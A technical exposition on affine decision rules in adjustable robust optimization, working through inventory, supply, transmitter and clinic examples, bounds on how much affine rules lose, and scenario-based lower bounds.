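Consider again the supplier whose cities need at most 1 unit in total, now with two cities. There is nothing to decide in advance, each unit costs 1, and yᵢ must be at least ζᵢ. The set Z has a single inequality, ζ₁ + ζ₂ ≤ 1, so every constraint needs only one multiplier. Write the rule as

y₁ = q₁ + p₁₁ζ₁ + p₁₂ζ₂ and y₂ = q₂ + p₂₁ζ₁ + p₂₂ζ₂.

The condition y ≥ 0 follows from yᵢ ≥ ζᵢ and can be left out. The linear program is then to minimize t subject to

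- q₁ + q₂ + v ≤ t, v ≥ p₁₁ + p₂₁, v ≥ p₁₂ + p₂₂ (cost),
- q₁ ≥ V₁, V₁ ≥ 1 − p₁₁, V₁ ≥ −p₁₂ (city 1),
- q₂ ≥ V₂, V₂ ≥ −p₂₁, V₂ ≥ 1 − p₂₂ (city 2),

with v, V₁ and V₂ nonnegative. It has ten unknowns and nine inequalities.

A static plan sets all four p's to zero, so q₁ and q₂ must each be at least 1, and the smallest possible t is 2. When the p's are free, adding the inequalities q₁ ≥ 1 − p₁₁, q₂ ≥ −p₂₁ and v ≥ p₁₁ + p₂₁ gives t ≥ 1. Setting q₁ = q₂ = 0, p₁₁ = p₂₂ = 1 and p₁₂ = p₂₁ = 0 achieves t = 1. This is the rule y₁ = ζ₁, y₂ = ζ₂, which gives each city exactly its demand.

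In the static plan, the cost constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ t contains no uncertain data. After the substitution it contains both demands, so the cap on their sum lowers the cost. An affine rule can introduce any part of the data into any constraint, so the shape of the whole set Z matters.

The program has other optimal solutions too. For any a, b ≥ 0 with a + b ≤ 1, the rule

y₁ = ζ₁ + a(1 − ζ₁ − ζ₂), y₂ = ζ₂ + b(1 − ζ₁ − ζ₂)

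also has a worst-case cost of 1. It ships some of the unused allowance for no reason, and a solver may well return such a rule, because the waste costs nothing in the worst case. Gorissen and colleagues recommend a remedy due to Iancu and Trichakis: solve a second time, keep the worst-case cost at its optimum, and minimize the cost for a typical value of the data. In this example, any typical demand with ζ₁ + ζ₂ below 1 makes a = b = 0 the only solution.

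### Orders that depend on past demand

The standard multistage example is an inventory over T months. In month t the firm orders wₜ units, then demand ζₜ arrives, and sₜ is the stock at the end of the month. A negative stock means that the firm owes goods to its customers. With a cost of o per unit ordered, k per unit held and b per unit owed, the firm minimizes C subject to

- C ≥ the sum over all months of o·wₜ + k·sₜ⁺ + b·sₜ⁻,
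- sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + wₜ − ζₜ,
- sₜ⁺ ≥ sₜ and sₜ⁺ ≥ 0 (goods held),
- sₜ⁻ ≥ −sₜ and sₜ⁻ ≥ 0 (goods owed),
- 0 ≤ wₜ ≤ M.

When the firm places the order for month t, it knows the demands of the earlier months only, so the rule is

wₜ = ωₜ + Ωₜ₁ζ₁ + … + Ωₜ,ₜ₋₁ζₜ₋₁.

The first order is a constant, ω₁. If Ω₂₁ = 1, the firm replaces in February every unit it sold in January. The bookkeeping variables sₜ, sₜ⁺ and sₜ⁻ can each be an affine function of the whole demand history ζ₁, …, ζ_T. The recourse is fixed because only the demands are uncertain. Over twelve months, the rules for the orders have 78 coefficients and those for the bookkeeping variables have 468.

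If each demand ζₜ lies in its own interval [lₜ, uₜ], simpler inequalities can replace the dual. A constraint p₀ + p₁ζ₁ + … + p_Tζ_T ≤ 0 holds for all such demands exactly when there are numbers z₁, …, z_T with zₜ ≥ lₜpₜ and zₜ ≥ uₜpₜ for every t, and p₀ + z₁ + … + z_T ≤ 0. Each zₜ is an upper bound on pₜζₜ, which is largest at one end of the interval.

Sometimes the planner does not directly observe the unknowns in the model. Gorissen and colleagues give an example in which demand over two months is a mixture of the scenarios (10, 10), (10, 11) and (11, 11), with unknown weights ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ that add up to 1. First-month demand is then 10 + ζ₃. A planner who sees a demand of 10 knows that ζ₃ = 0 but cannot tell the first two scenarios apart. A rule for the second month may therefore use ζ₁ + ζ₂ but not ζ₁ alone. Writing the rule as a function of observed demand has the same effect and is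 easier to read.

Getting the timing of the bookkeeping variables wrong can change the real decisions as well as the computed cost. Delage and Iancu (2015), in *Robust Multistage Decision Making*, give a one-month example in which an order w costs 0.5 per unit, goods held or owed cost 1 per unit, and demand ζ is anywhere from 0 to 2. If the amounts held and owed, s⁺ and s⁻, are fixed before demand is known, they must be at least w and 2 − w. The computed cost is then 2 + 0.5w, so ordering nothing seems best, at a cost of 2. But ordering 1 unit costs at most 1.5, because the firm ends up with at most one unit too many or too few.

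Affine rules for s⁺ and s⁻ give the right order here, w = 1. With that order, the rules s⁺ = 1 − ζ/2 and s⁻ = ζ/2 satisfy all the constraints and always sum to 1, so the computed worst-case cost is 1.5. They overstate the cost in the middle of the range. At ζ = 1 the firm has nothing left over and owes nothing, but the computed cost includes half a unit of each. This doesn't affect the worst-case cost here, because the worst cases are at the two ends of the range.

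### Equations with uncertain data

The stock equation in month 1 is s₁ = s₀ + w₁ − ζ₁, which fixed numbers cannot satisfy for more than one demand. If s₁ follows the rule σ₁ + S₁₁ζ₁, the equation becomes

σ₁ + S₁₁ζ₁ = s₀ + ω₁ − ζ₁,

and it holds for every ζ₁ when σ₁ = s₀ + ω₁ and S₁₁ = −1. For month 2, matching the terms in the same way gives σ₂ = σ₁ + ω₂, S₂₁ = Ω₂₁ − 1 and S₂₂ = −1. One equation with uncertain data has turned into several ordinary equations between coefficients, all of them linear. They also have a direct meaning. If the firm replaces everything it sold in January, then Ω₂₁ = 1 and S₂₁ = 0, so January's demand has no effect on the stock at the end of February.

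The same difficulty can arise in a problem that originally had no equations. Gorissen and colleagues give the example (2 + ζ)x ≤ 1, which holds for every ζ between −1 and 1 if x is between 0 and 1/3. Modelers often turn such an inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable s ≥ 0, which gives (2 + ζ)x + s = 1. If s is a fixed number, the equation can hold for all ζ only when x = 0. With the affine rule s = 1 − 2x − xζ, x can again be as large as 1/3.

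Gorissen and colleagues note that eliminating a bookkeeping variable is equivalent to giving it an affine rule if the variable's own coefficient is certain and the equation is linear in ζ. They recommend elimination because it leaves fewer unknowns. The choice of variable matters, however. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ can all adjust, and that

ζ₁x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ + ζ₂x₃ ≤ 5.

Eliminating x₂ keeps the coefficients in the inequality linear in the data. Eliminating x₁ introduces 1/ζ₁, and eliminating x₃ introduces the product ζ₁ζ₂. The planner should not eliminate a here-and-now decision, because its value would then depend on data that the planner doesn't have yet.

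Extra conditions are easy to add to the affine model. A ban on owing goods, a shared warehouse or a delay in the sales figures adds linear constraints or forces some coefficients to zero. Such conditions are much harder to handle in dynamic programming. Delage and Iancu point out that it requires tracking the entire demand history if the demands of different months are linked in an arbitrary way, but only the current stock if each demand has its own interval. Even then, the work grows exponentially with the number of products, and *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* describes four products as already too many. For one product with separate demand intervals, affine rules can be compared with the dynamic programming solution, and the best affine rule is optimal among all rules.

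### Without fixed recourse

If a wait-and-see decision has an uncertain coefficient, the planner has to make sure that a quadratic function of ζ stays nonnegative throughout Z. The small problem whose static cost grew without limit is of this kind. Its constraints are x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂, and x₂ can wait. The rule x₂ = q + pζ turns the second constraint into

x₁ − 2q − (2p − q)ζ + pζ² ≥ 0.

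With x₁ = 1 + √2, q = 1 and p = x₁/2, the left-hand side equals 1.207(ζ − 0.586)² after rounding. A square is never negative, so the constraint holds for every ζ. The affine rule therefore guarantees a bound of 1 + √2, the same bound that the best adjustable plan reaches when ζ can be as large as 0.586.

A similar certificate works whenever Z is a ball or an ellipsoid. To show that a quadratic function f is nonnegative on the ball of radius ρ, it is enough to find a number λ ≥ 0 such that

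f(ζ) − λ(ρ² − ‖ζ‖²) ≥ 0 for every ζ, inside the ball or not.

Inside the ball the subtracted term is nonnegative, so f must be too. Conversely, by the S-lemma, such a λ exists whenever f is nonnegative on the ball. A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the entries of this matrix are linear in λ and the coefficients of the rule. The problem therefore becomes a semidefinite program, which is harder than a linear program but can still be solved efficiently.

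If Z is the intersection of J ellipsoids centered at the origin, the certificate uses one multiplier for each ellipsoid. Every rule that passes the test still satisfies the constraints throughout Z, but the test may also reject some rules that satisfy them. The lecture notes show that any rule that fails the test violates a constraint once Z is enlarged by a factor that grows only like the square root of ln J.

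For other sets there may be no efficient method. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that treating the products ζᵢζⱼ as additional data always makes the constraints linear again, but the new uncertainty set, the convex hull of all possible combinations of data and products, is usually intractable. It is tractable for ellipsoids and short lists of scenarios, but not for a box, because finding the largest possible sum of (ζᵢ − ζⱼ)² over the links of a network is then MAXCUT again.

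### The size of P

Even with fixed recourse, the matrix P gets large when there are many stages. The order in month t has t coefficients, so the total grows with the square of the horizon, and the dual program adds multipliers for every constraint. Lu and Sturt (2022), in *On the Sparsity of Optimal Linear Decision Rules in Robust Optimization*, cite a case in which the program can exceed a computer's memory at 75 stages, while real applications often have hundreds.

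Many of these coefficients turn out to be unnecessary. Lu and Sturt study a firm with E factories and one warehouse, where demand in each of T periods lies in its own interval and the stock must stay between two limits. The affine rules have ½ET(T + 1) coefficients. Lu and Sturt prove that, if an optimal affine rule exists, there is one with at most 2 + 8E + 10T + 6ET nonzero coefficients. For five factories the two formulas give:

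| Periods | Coefficients in the rules | Bound on the nonzero ones |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 390 | 522 |
| 60 | 9,150 | 2,442 |
| 240 | 144,600 | 9,642 |

The bound is useless over 12 periods because it exceeds the number of coefficients. Over 240 periods, at most about 7% of the coefficients need to be nonzero.

The theorem does not identify which coefficients need to be nonzero, so Lu and Sturt's algorithm searches for them by trial. It allows a small set of coefficients to be nonzero, solves the problem, uses the dual prices to find which others would lower the cost, and updates the set. Forcing most coefficients to zero also makes many constraints of the dual program redundant, which makes that program smaller. With 240 periods and five factories, the algorithm came within 1% of the optimal affine cost more than 32 times as fast as leading linear programming solvers.

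A modeler can also decide in advance which coefficients to leave out. *Robust Optimization for Green Ammonia Production* (2026) plans a plant that runs on solar and wind power, and lets each flow at time t depend only on the two forecast errors at time t. The number of coefficients then grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. For a week of hourly decisions, each flow needs 336 response coefficients, compared with 56,448 for a rule that uses every forecast error of the week. But the rule for one hour cannot make up for a wind shortfall in the previous hour.

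El Housni and Goyal simplify the rule differently, for problems in which demands have a common budget and the matrix B has no negative entries. They compute the cheapest way vᵢ of covering one unit of demand i later. Demands that are cheap to cover relative to their share of the budget get the response vᵢ, multiplied by the actual demand and by the fraction that the advance decisions leave uncovered. A static plan covers the rest. The solver no longer has to find a full matrix P, so the number of second-stage unknowns falls from the order of nm to the order of n + m.

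With 100 demands and 100 later decisions, the best affine rule took several minutes to compute and the simplified one took a few seconds. With 200 of each, the best rule took more than an hour and the simplified one less than two minutes. The simplified rule cost at most 15% more than the best affine rule, and this gap did not widen as the problems grew. Whether 15% is acceptable depends on the application, but a planner who has to solve the problem again every hour may not have time to compute the best rule.

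### Older roots in control and stochastic programming

Engineers used such rules long before 2004. Delage and Iancu trace a parallel line of work in control theory to Witsenhausen's thesis, which described unknown disturbances by a set instead of a probability distribution. Bertsekas and Rhodes later studied when a controller can keep a system within prescribed limits whatever disturbances occur, and showed that under some conditions a control linear in the system's state is enough.

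Controllers usually respond to measurements of the system, which makes the optimization harder. Suppose the inventory manager bases each order on the current stock, so that wₜ = aₜ − Gₜsₜ₋₁. The stock s₂ then depends on G₂, so the order w₃ = a₃ − G₃s₂ contains the product G₂G₃. Orders in later months contain longer products, and the problem is no longer linear in the unknown coefficients.

The lecture notes solve this by separating the disturbances from the effects of the control. Alongside the real system, the controller runs a model that starts from zero, receives the same control actions and has no disturbances. The difference between the real and the modeled measurements is called the purified output. For the inventory, it is the initial stock minus all demand so far, whatever the manager has ordered. Every affine rule based on the measurements is equivalent to one based on the purified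 outputs, and vice versa. With purified outputs, all stocks and orders are linear in the rule's coefficients, so the robust problem is as easy to solve as one with fixed recourse. However, some simple restrictions on the original rule, such as responding only to the latest measurement, become nonlinear conditions on the new coefficients.

Abraham Charnes proposed affine rules for multistage problems in stochastic programming. According to the lecture notes, researchers soon realized that these rules can be far from optimal for minimizing expected cost, and forgot about them for many years.

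## How much is lost by using affine rules

Measuring exactly how much an affine rule loses requires knowing the true optimum, which is usually too hard to compute. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* reports an experiment on single-product inventories, where dynamic programming can find the true optimum.

In the experiment, a firm orders one product over ten periods and must keep its stock between two positive limits. Each period's demand lies in its own interval. The experimenters randomly generated data sets with varied costs and uncertainty levels between 10% and 50%, then discarded those that no plan could handle, which left 768 problems. For each, they computed the worst-case cost of the best static plan, the best affine plan and the best plan of any kind.

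The affine plan matched the true optimum in all 768 problems, which surprised the experimenters. The static plan often did much worse.

| Static cost divided by affine cost | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 23% |
| Above 2, up to 10 | 14% |
| Above 10, up to 1,000 | 11% |
| No static plan exists | 15% |

The last row can be explained with an example in which demand is 100 units a month, give or take 10. If orders are fixed in advance, the deviations add up, and after ten months the stock may be as much as 100 units above or below its planned level. No fixed schedule works if the two stock limits are less than 200 units apart. A firm that adds last month's deviation to its usual order stays within 10 units of the planned level, so limits 20 units apart are enough.

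### Why one product is a special case

Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2010) proved that the result of the experiment was no accident. Their theorem applies when

- the stock, the order and the demand in each period are single numbers, and the new stock is a linear function of the old stock, the order and the demand,
- every demand has its own interval, so that the uncertainty set is a box,
- every order has its own fixed lower and upper limit,
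- the ordering cost is linear and the cost of holding or owing stock is convex, and
- the firm minimizes the worst-case total cost.

Some affine rule based on past demands then has the lowest worst-case cost of all rules. The theorem also covers limits on the stock, because they can be written as a convex cost that is infinite when the stock is outside the limits.

The best response to each demand need not be affine, as a small example shows. A firm has 1 unit in stock. It sees a first demand ζ₁ between 0 and 2, orders w ≥ 0 units for free, and then faces a second demand ζ₂ between 0 and 1. Each unit left over or owed at the end costs 1. The firm wants half a unit in stock before the second demand, since it then ends up at most half a unit over or short. If ζ₁ is below ½, it already has more than that and cannot send any back, so it orders nothing. The best response is therefore w = max(0,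 ζ₁ − ½), which has a kink at ζ₁ = ½.

The worst case under this rule is no demand at all, which leaves the firm with 1 unit and a cost of 1. The affine rule w = ¾ζ₁ also keeps the cost to at most 1, because the stock before the second demand stays between ½ and 1. With the best fixed order, w = ½, the cost can reach 1.5. But the affine rule can cost more than the rule with the kink in the middle of the range. At ζ₁ = 1, it can cost up to ¾, compared with ½.

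That waste matters to a firm that minimizes average cost. If the two demands are independent and uniformly distributed, the rule with the kink costs 0.271 on average. The best affine rule is now w = ⅝ζ₁, which costs 0.3125 on average, or 15% more. According to the lecture notes, the loss in average cost is often significant.

The proof of the theorem works forward in time and follows two quantities, the cost so far and the current stock.

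1. Suppose the orders of the first k periods follow affine rules. The current stock and a suitable upper bound on the cost so far are then affine functions of the k demands seen.
2. As these demands range over their box, the pair (cost, stock) fills a polygon with at most 2k corners.
3. The lowest worst-case cost of the remaining periods is a convex function of the current stock. The worst total therefore occurs at a corner on the high-cost side of the polygon, and that side has at most k + 1 corners.
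4. An affine rule for the next order has k + 1 coefficients, so it can take any chosen values at those corners. Most of the work lies in showing that some choice also respects the order limits throughout the box and leaves the worst total unchanged.

The lecture notes call the theorem "fragile" and report that it does not extend to two products or to a limit on cumulative orders. With two products there are two stock levels to track, so the polygon becomes a three-dimensional solid. Over six periods, an affine rule has 13 coefficients, one for each of the 12 demands plus a constant, but the solid can have 134 corners. A limit on cumulative orders also adds a quantity to track, the total ordered so far.

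### Other problems where affine rules lose nothing

The number of corners also explains the earlier example of the supplier whose cities need at most 1 unit in total. The possible demands form a simplex, which has only m + 1 corners in m dimensions, so an affine rule can always match the later decisions of the best adjustable plan at every corner. With fixed recourse, the constraints and the bound on the cost are all linear in ζ under this rule, so they hold throughout the simplex if they hold at the corners. Bertsimas and Goyal used this argument in 2012 to prove that affine rules are optimal for two-stage problems with uncertain demands in a simplex.

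The lecture notes apply the same argument to a box, which is a product of intervals, each a one-dimensional simplex. If a rule is the sum of a function of ζ₁, a function of ζ₂ and so on, then some affine rule with the same information does at least as well in the worst case, however curved those functions are. On a box, a more complicated rule can therefore help only if it responds to combinations of the unknowns.

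Georghiou, Tsoukalas and Wiesemann (2025), in *On the Optimality of Affine Decision Rules in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey several other results of this kind. In one of them, affine rules are optimal for a two-stage medical supply chain with a budget on demand, provided that the supply network is a tree. Most of these results depend on the shape of the uncertainty set. Their own theorem puts no condition on the set at all, and restricts the constraints instead:

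- The cost never falls when a later decision y increases.
- Some constraints push y up, and the data enter them in an affine way.
- The other constraints only limit y from above.
- For some optimal choice of the here-and-now decisions, as many of the first group of constraints as there are later decisions imply all the rest of that group. Written as My ≥ r(ζ), they have a matrix M whose inverse contains no negative numbers.

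Under these conditions, My ≥ r(ζ) implies y ≥ M⁻¹r(ζ). So M⁻¹r(ζ) is the smallest possible y in every component and is therefore optimal. It is also affine in ζ.

Suppose, for example, that a delivery truck follows a fixed route. It can't reach a stop before it has left the previous one and driven the distance between them, so its earliest arrival time at each stop is a sum of driving times. But if a job can start only after two trucks have arrived, its earliest starting time is the later of two arrival times. Which of the two constraints binds depends on the driving times, so the best response has a kink.

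Where the theorem applies, the affine rule is optimal for every ζ, not only the worst one, so it is also optimal for average cost. Georghiou and colleagues show that if any one of the conditions is dropped, affine rules are not optimal for some problems. But the conditions are not necessary, since they also give a small problem that violates all of the conditions and for which an affine rule is still optimal.

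### Losses that grow with the problem

In the smallest example of a loss in the lecture notes, ζ = (ζ₁, ζ₂) lies in the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The planner fixes x now and chooses y later. The problem is to minimize x subject to

y ≥ |ζ₁| and x ≥ y + |3ζ₁ + 4ζ₂|/5.

The best response is y = |ζ₁|, and the worst-case cost is 4/√5, about 1.79. An affine rule y = q + p₁ζ₁ + p₂ζ₂ must be at least 1 at both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Its average over these two points is q, so q ≥ 1. At (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), the last term of the second constraint equals 1, so averaging the constraint over this pair gives x ≥ q + 1 ≥ 2. The static choice y = 1 achieves a cost of 2, so the best affine rule does no better than the static choice, and the worst-case cost of both is 12% above the optimum.

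The same averaging argument can show much larger losses. Suppose m quantities may deviate up or down, with |ζ₁| + … + |ζₘ| ≤ 1, and the planner needs yᵢ ≥ |ζᵢ| at a cost of 1 per unit. Choosing yᵢ = |ζᵢ| never costs more than 1. An affine rule for yᵢ must be at least 1 both when ζᵢ = 1 and when ζᵢ = −1, so its constant term qᵢ, which is the average of those two values, is also at least 1. The planner therefore pays at least m even when nothing deviates. If the total of the yᵢ may not exceed 1, no affine plan exists, although yᵢ = |ζᵢ| still works.

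Affine rules do better when the unknowns are demands and the demands, costs and coefficients are all nonnegative. For two-stage problems of this kind, with here-and-now decisions restricted only by x ≥ 0, Bertsimas and Goyal proved that the best affine plan costs at most a constant times √m times the optimum, where m is the number of demands. *Beyond Worst-case* gives an example in which the loss grows like √m.

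One can picture it with m radio transmitters, one in each of m districts. A transmitter running at power 1 produces a signal of strength 1 in its own district and 1/√m in every other district, and signals add up. Power is the only cost. With 100 districts, the extreme cases are that

- one district needs a signal of 1 and the others need none, or
- one district needs nothing and the other 99 need a signal of 0.1.

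An operator who knows the need uses a total power of 1 in both cases. In the first, one transmitter runs at full power. In the second, all 100 transmitters run at 0.01, and every district receives 0.109.

An affine rule cannot handle both cases with low total power. If each transmitter matches the need in its own district, 99 of them run at 0.1 each in the second case, for a total power of 9.9. If they respond more weakly, every transmitter must also run at some base level all the time. By symmetry, it is enough to consider rules with the same three coefficients for every transmitter. The best of these needs a total power of m√m/(2m − 1), or roughly half of √m.

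| Districts | Static | Best affine rule | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 400 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 50.0 | 1 |

### Budgeted sets

A budgeted set can also give the demands different weights. Each demand ζᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and w₁ζ₁ + … + wₘζₘ ≤ 1, where wᵢ is the share of the budget that demand i uses at its maximum. For such sets, El Housni and Goyal proved that the loss factor grows no faster than log n / log log n, where n is the number of later decisions. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000,000, this expression rises from 3.0 to 5.3, while √n rises from 10 to 1,000. The coefficients must again be nonnegative, but the here-and-now decisions may have upper limits or other linear constraints.

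Their proof bounds the cost of a rule of the simplified form described earlier, which responds linearly to cheap demands and uses a static plan for the rest. Let OPT be the optimal cost and let β = 4 log n / log log n. Call demand i cheap if covering the part of it that the optimal x leaves uncovered costs at most β · wᵢ · OPT.

The shares in use never add up to more than 1, so the linear part costs at most β · OPT. The static part covers all the expensive demands at once and costs at most (1 + β) · OPT, including the here-and-now decisions. If covering them all cost more than that, a randomized rounding of the dual prices would yield a group of expensive demands that fits within the budget and costs more than OPT to cover. But the optimal plan covers every group within the budget for at most OPT, so no such group can exist.

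The total is at most (1 + 2β) · OPT. For n = 100 that factor is about 25, so the theorem limits how fast the loss can grow with n but gives a planner little assurance about a problem of ordinary size. If the set has L budgets, which may overlap, El Housni and Goyal's bound is L times as large, and it also requires that scaling up a feasible x keeps it feasible.

### Could a different fast method do better?

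Earlier work by Feige and colleagues suggests that, on budgeted sets, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat affine rules in the worst case by more than a constant factor. They showed that no such algorithm can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly than log n / log log n, even if all the shares wᵢ are equal and all coefficients are 0 or 1.

This lower bound rests on the unproved assumption that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance of size N in time 2^O(√N), where the exponent is at most a constant times √N. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each.

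The better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis makes a stronger claim, that the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of variables. It turned out to be false in October 2026, when the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both published faster algorithms found by their models. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

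2^O(N log log N / √log N), where N is the number of variables.

The exponent grows more slowly than N, which refutes the hypothesis, but much faster than √N. For N = 1,000,000, ignoring the constants hidden in the O, it is about 700,000, compared with 1,000 for √N. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that also counts the solutions. A 2^o(n) bound means only that the exponent grows more slowly than n, not necessarily that it is of order √n.

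The assumption behind the lower bound therefore survives both results as stated, but it has lost the support it had from the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithms also don't change what computers can solve today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

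The upper bound on the loss from affine rules would hold even if someone found a 2^O(√N) algorithm for 3-SAT. It would then be an open question whether another fast method could guarantee a smaller loss.

### Networks

The guarantees for covering problems require nonnegative coefficients. Shipments between warehouses violate this condition because a shipment adds stock in one place and removes it in another. El Housni and Goyal show that the ratio can then be unbounded, even with a single budget.

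In their example, there are m locations, with m at least 4. Half are depots and half are shops, and each can hold 1 unit. Stock is free at the depots and costs 1 per unit at the shops. Shipping from any depot to any shop is free, and there are no other routes. Depots have customers too, so each location may need up to 1 unit, but total demand is at most m/2.

The best adjustable plan costs nothing. The firm fills every depot, which gives it m/2 units, and ships them wherever demand arises.

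The shipment from depot i to shop j must be zero when depot i needs its whole unit (ζᵢ = 1), whatever the demand elsewhere. An affine rule can satisfy this only if it has the form aᵢⱼ(1 − ζᵢ), so the shipment cannot respond to demand at the shop. Since the depot has 1 unit, its coefficients aᵢⱼ add up to at most 1 over all the shops.

Now suppose shop j needs a full unit, and so does every depot except depot i. The shop receives only aᵢⱼ from depot i, so it must hold at least 1 − aᵢⱼ of its own. Summing this over all m/2 shops, with i fixed, gives a cost of at least m/2 − 1. With 20 locations, the affine plan costs 9 and the static plan 10, while the optimum is 0.

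### Why random problems are easier

The transmitters and the depots are carefully built examples. To find out how affine rules perform on less contrived problems, *Beyond Worst-case* takes two-stage covering problems whose coefficients are random. If the entries of the matrix B that multiplies the later decisions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best affine plan costs at most

2 / (1 − ε) times the optimum, with ε = 2√(log m / n),

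with probability at least 1 − 1/m, once m and n are large enough. With 10,000 demands and as many later decisions the factor is 2.13, and with 100 of each the formula gives 3.5. The bound holds for every convex uncertainty set, including sets for which the worst-case loss is of order √m.

The dual problem explains this. By linear programming duality, the lowest cost of covering demand ζ is the largest value of πᵀζ over all price vectors π ≥ 0 that satisfy Bᵀπ ≤ g, where g contains the costs of the later decisions. The adjustable problem therefore has a second version, in which the prices π serve as the uncertain data. Bertsimas and de Ruiter had shown that the best affine plan has the same cost in both versions, so a planner can look at the shape of the set of prices instead of the shape of Z.

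Let every later decision cost 1 per unit. Each column of B then gives a constraint

B₁ⱼπ₁ + … + Bₘⱼπₘ ≤ 1.

No coefficient exceeds 1, so any prices that add up to at most 1 satisfy all these constraints. Averaging the n constraints gives a constraint whose coefficients are all close to ½, so the prices can add up to at most about 2. The set of prices therefore contains a simplex and fits inside that simplex scaled up by a factor of about 2. Affine rules are optimal on a simplex, so they lose at most a factor of about 2 here.

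For other distributions with a fixed range, the factor is the largest possible coefficient divided by the average one. In the transmitter example, the largest coefficient is 1 and the average is close to 1/√m, so the same argument allows a loss of order √m. *Beyond Worst-case* proves that the loss is still of order √m with high probability if every signal outside a transmitter's own district is multiplied by an independent random number between 0 and 1, so the result does not depend on the example's exact numbers. Affine rules can do badly on a random problem, but only if its coefficients have this kind of structure, with a few large entries and many small ones that shrink as the problem grows.

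The measured losses are much smaller than the factor of 2. The results below are for uniform coefficients, with 20 random problems of each size.

| Demands | Average loss | Largest loss | Time for the exact optimum | Time for the affine plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 11 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 2% | 4% | 111 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 30 | 1% | 2% | 761 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

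When the coefficients were absolute values of draws from a normal distribution, the losses were at most 3%. With 40 or more demands, the exact method failed to finish most problems within three hours, while the affine plan for 50 demands took about 15 seconds to compute. The experiments left out the here-and-now decisions to keep the exact problem manageable, so they are weaker evidence for problems in which the planner must choose x well. They also do not cover networks like the depots and shops.

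### Measuring the loss on one problem

For a particular problem, a planner can often bound the loss more tightly than general bounds do. The cost of the affine plan is an upper bound on the optimal cost, so if the planner also has a lower bound, the loss is at most the difference between the two.

One way to get a lower bound on the true optimum is to solve a linear program for a short list of scenarios in Z, with a single x and separate later decisions for each scenario. The bound holds because any plan that works throughout Z also works for the scenarios on the list.

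Sometimes one scenario is enough to show that an affine plan loses nothing. In the earlier example with two warehouses and two stores, the adjustable optimum was 450. An affine plan achieves this with 1 unit in warehouse 1 and half a unit in warehouse 2. Warehouse 1 ships ζ₁ to store 1 and the remaining 1 − ζ₁ to store 2, and warehouse 2 always ships its half unit to store 2. The lower bound comes from the scenario in which store 1 needs 1 unit and store 2 needs half a unit. Even a planner who knew this in advance would have to bring in and ship 1.5 units at 300 each, for a total of 450. The planner can therefore establish that the affine plan is optimal without solving the exact problem.

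A single scenario gives too weak a lower bound when x can be tailored to it. Suppose two wards cannot share supplies and together need at most 1 unit. A unit costs 1 now and 3 later. If the only scenario is that ward 1 needs 1 unit, buying that unit now is enough, and the lower bound is 1. Adding the scenario in which ward 2 needs the unit instead raises the lower bound to 2, because the same x has to serve both scenarios. Buying a unit for each ward now costs 2, so that plan is optimal.

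The dual of this linear program gives a certificate that is easy to check. In the general two-stage problem, with cost cᵀx now and gᵀy later and the constraint Ax + By ≥ ζ, give each scenario ζˢ a weight λₛ ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1, and a price vector πˢ ≥ 0 with Bᵀπˢ ≤ g. For any x ≥ 0, covering the rest of ζˢ later costs at least (πˢ)ᵀ(ζˢ − Ax). The worst case is at least as expensive as the weighted average, so the total cost is at least

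∑ λₛ(πˢ)ᵀζˢ + (c − Aᵀ∑ λₛπˢ)ᵀx.

If no component of the bracket is negative, the second term is at least zero for every x ≥ 0, so the first term is a lower bound on the cost of every plan, affine or not. For the two wards, we can give each scenario a weight of ½ and set the price at 2 for the ward in need and 0 for the other. The average price for each ward is then 1, which equals the cost of buying now, so the bracket is zero and the bound is ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2.

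A good starting list contains the scenarios in which the affine plan's constraints hold with no slack. If the gap stays wide, the affine rule may be poor, or the list may be missing scenarios that would raise the bound. Adding a scenario never lowers the bound, so the planner can keep extending the list until the gap is acceptably small or the linear program becomes too large to solve.

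## Methods beyond affine rules: scenarios, partitions and prepared contingency plans

In *A Scenario Approach for Estimating the Suboptimality of Linear Decision Rules*, Hadjiyiannis, Goulart and Kuhn estimated how far affine rules are from the optimum by using lower bounds from lists of scenarios. With fixed recourse, such a bound is exact once the list contains every corner of the uncertainty set. The planner could then find the best adjustable plan by listing the corners, but there are usually far too many.

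A small example helps compare the alternatives. Two clinics may each need up to 10 doses of a drug, but no more than 15 between them, and they cannot share doses. Each dose costs 1 if stocked at a clinic now and 1.5 if delivered later in an emergency. A static plan has to provide 10 doses at each clinic, so it costs 20.

An affine rule saves nothing here. Write x₁ and x₂ for the stocks, and consider the demands (6⅔, 6⅔), which lie two thirds of the way from (0, 10) to (10, 5). Clinic 1 must receive at least 10 − x₁ doses at (10, 5) and cannot receive fewer than zero at (0, 10). An affine rule therefore delivers at least ⅔(10 − x₁) to it at the point in between. The same holds for clinic 2, so the total cost at that point is at least

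x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 · ⅔(20 − x₁ − x₂) = 20.

The best adjustable plan costs 17.5. It stocks 5 doses at each clinic and delivers whatever is missing, which is never more than 5 doses in total.

### One copy of the later decisions for each corner

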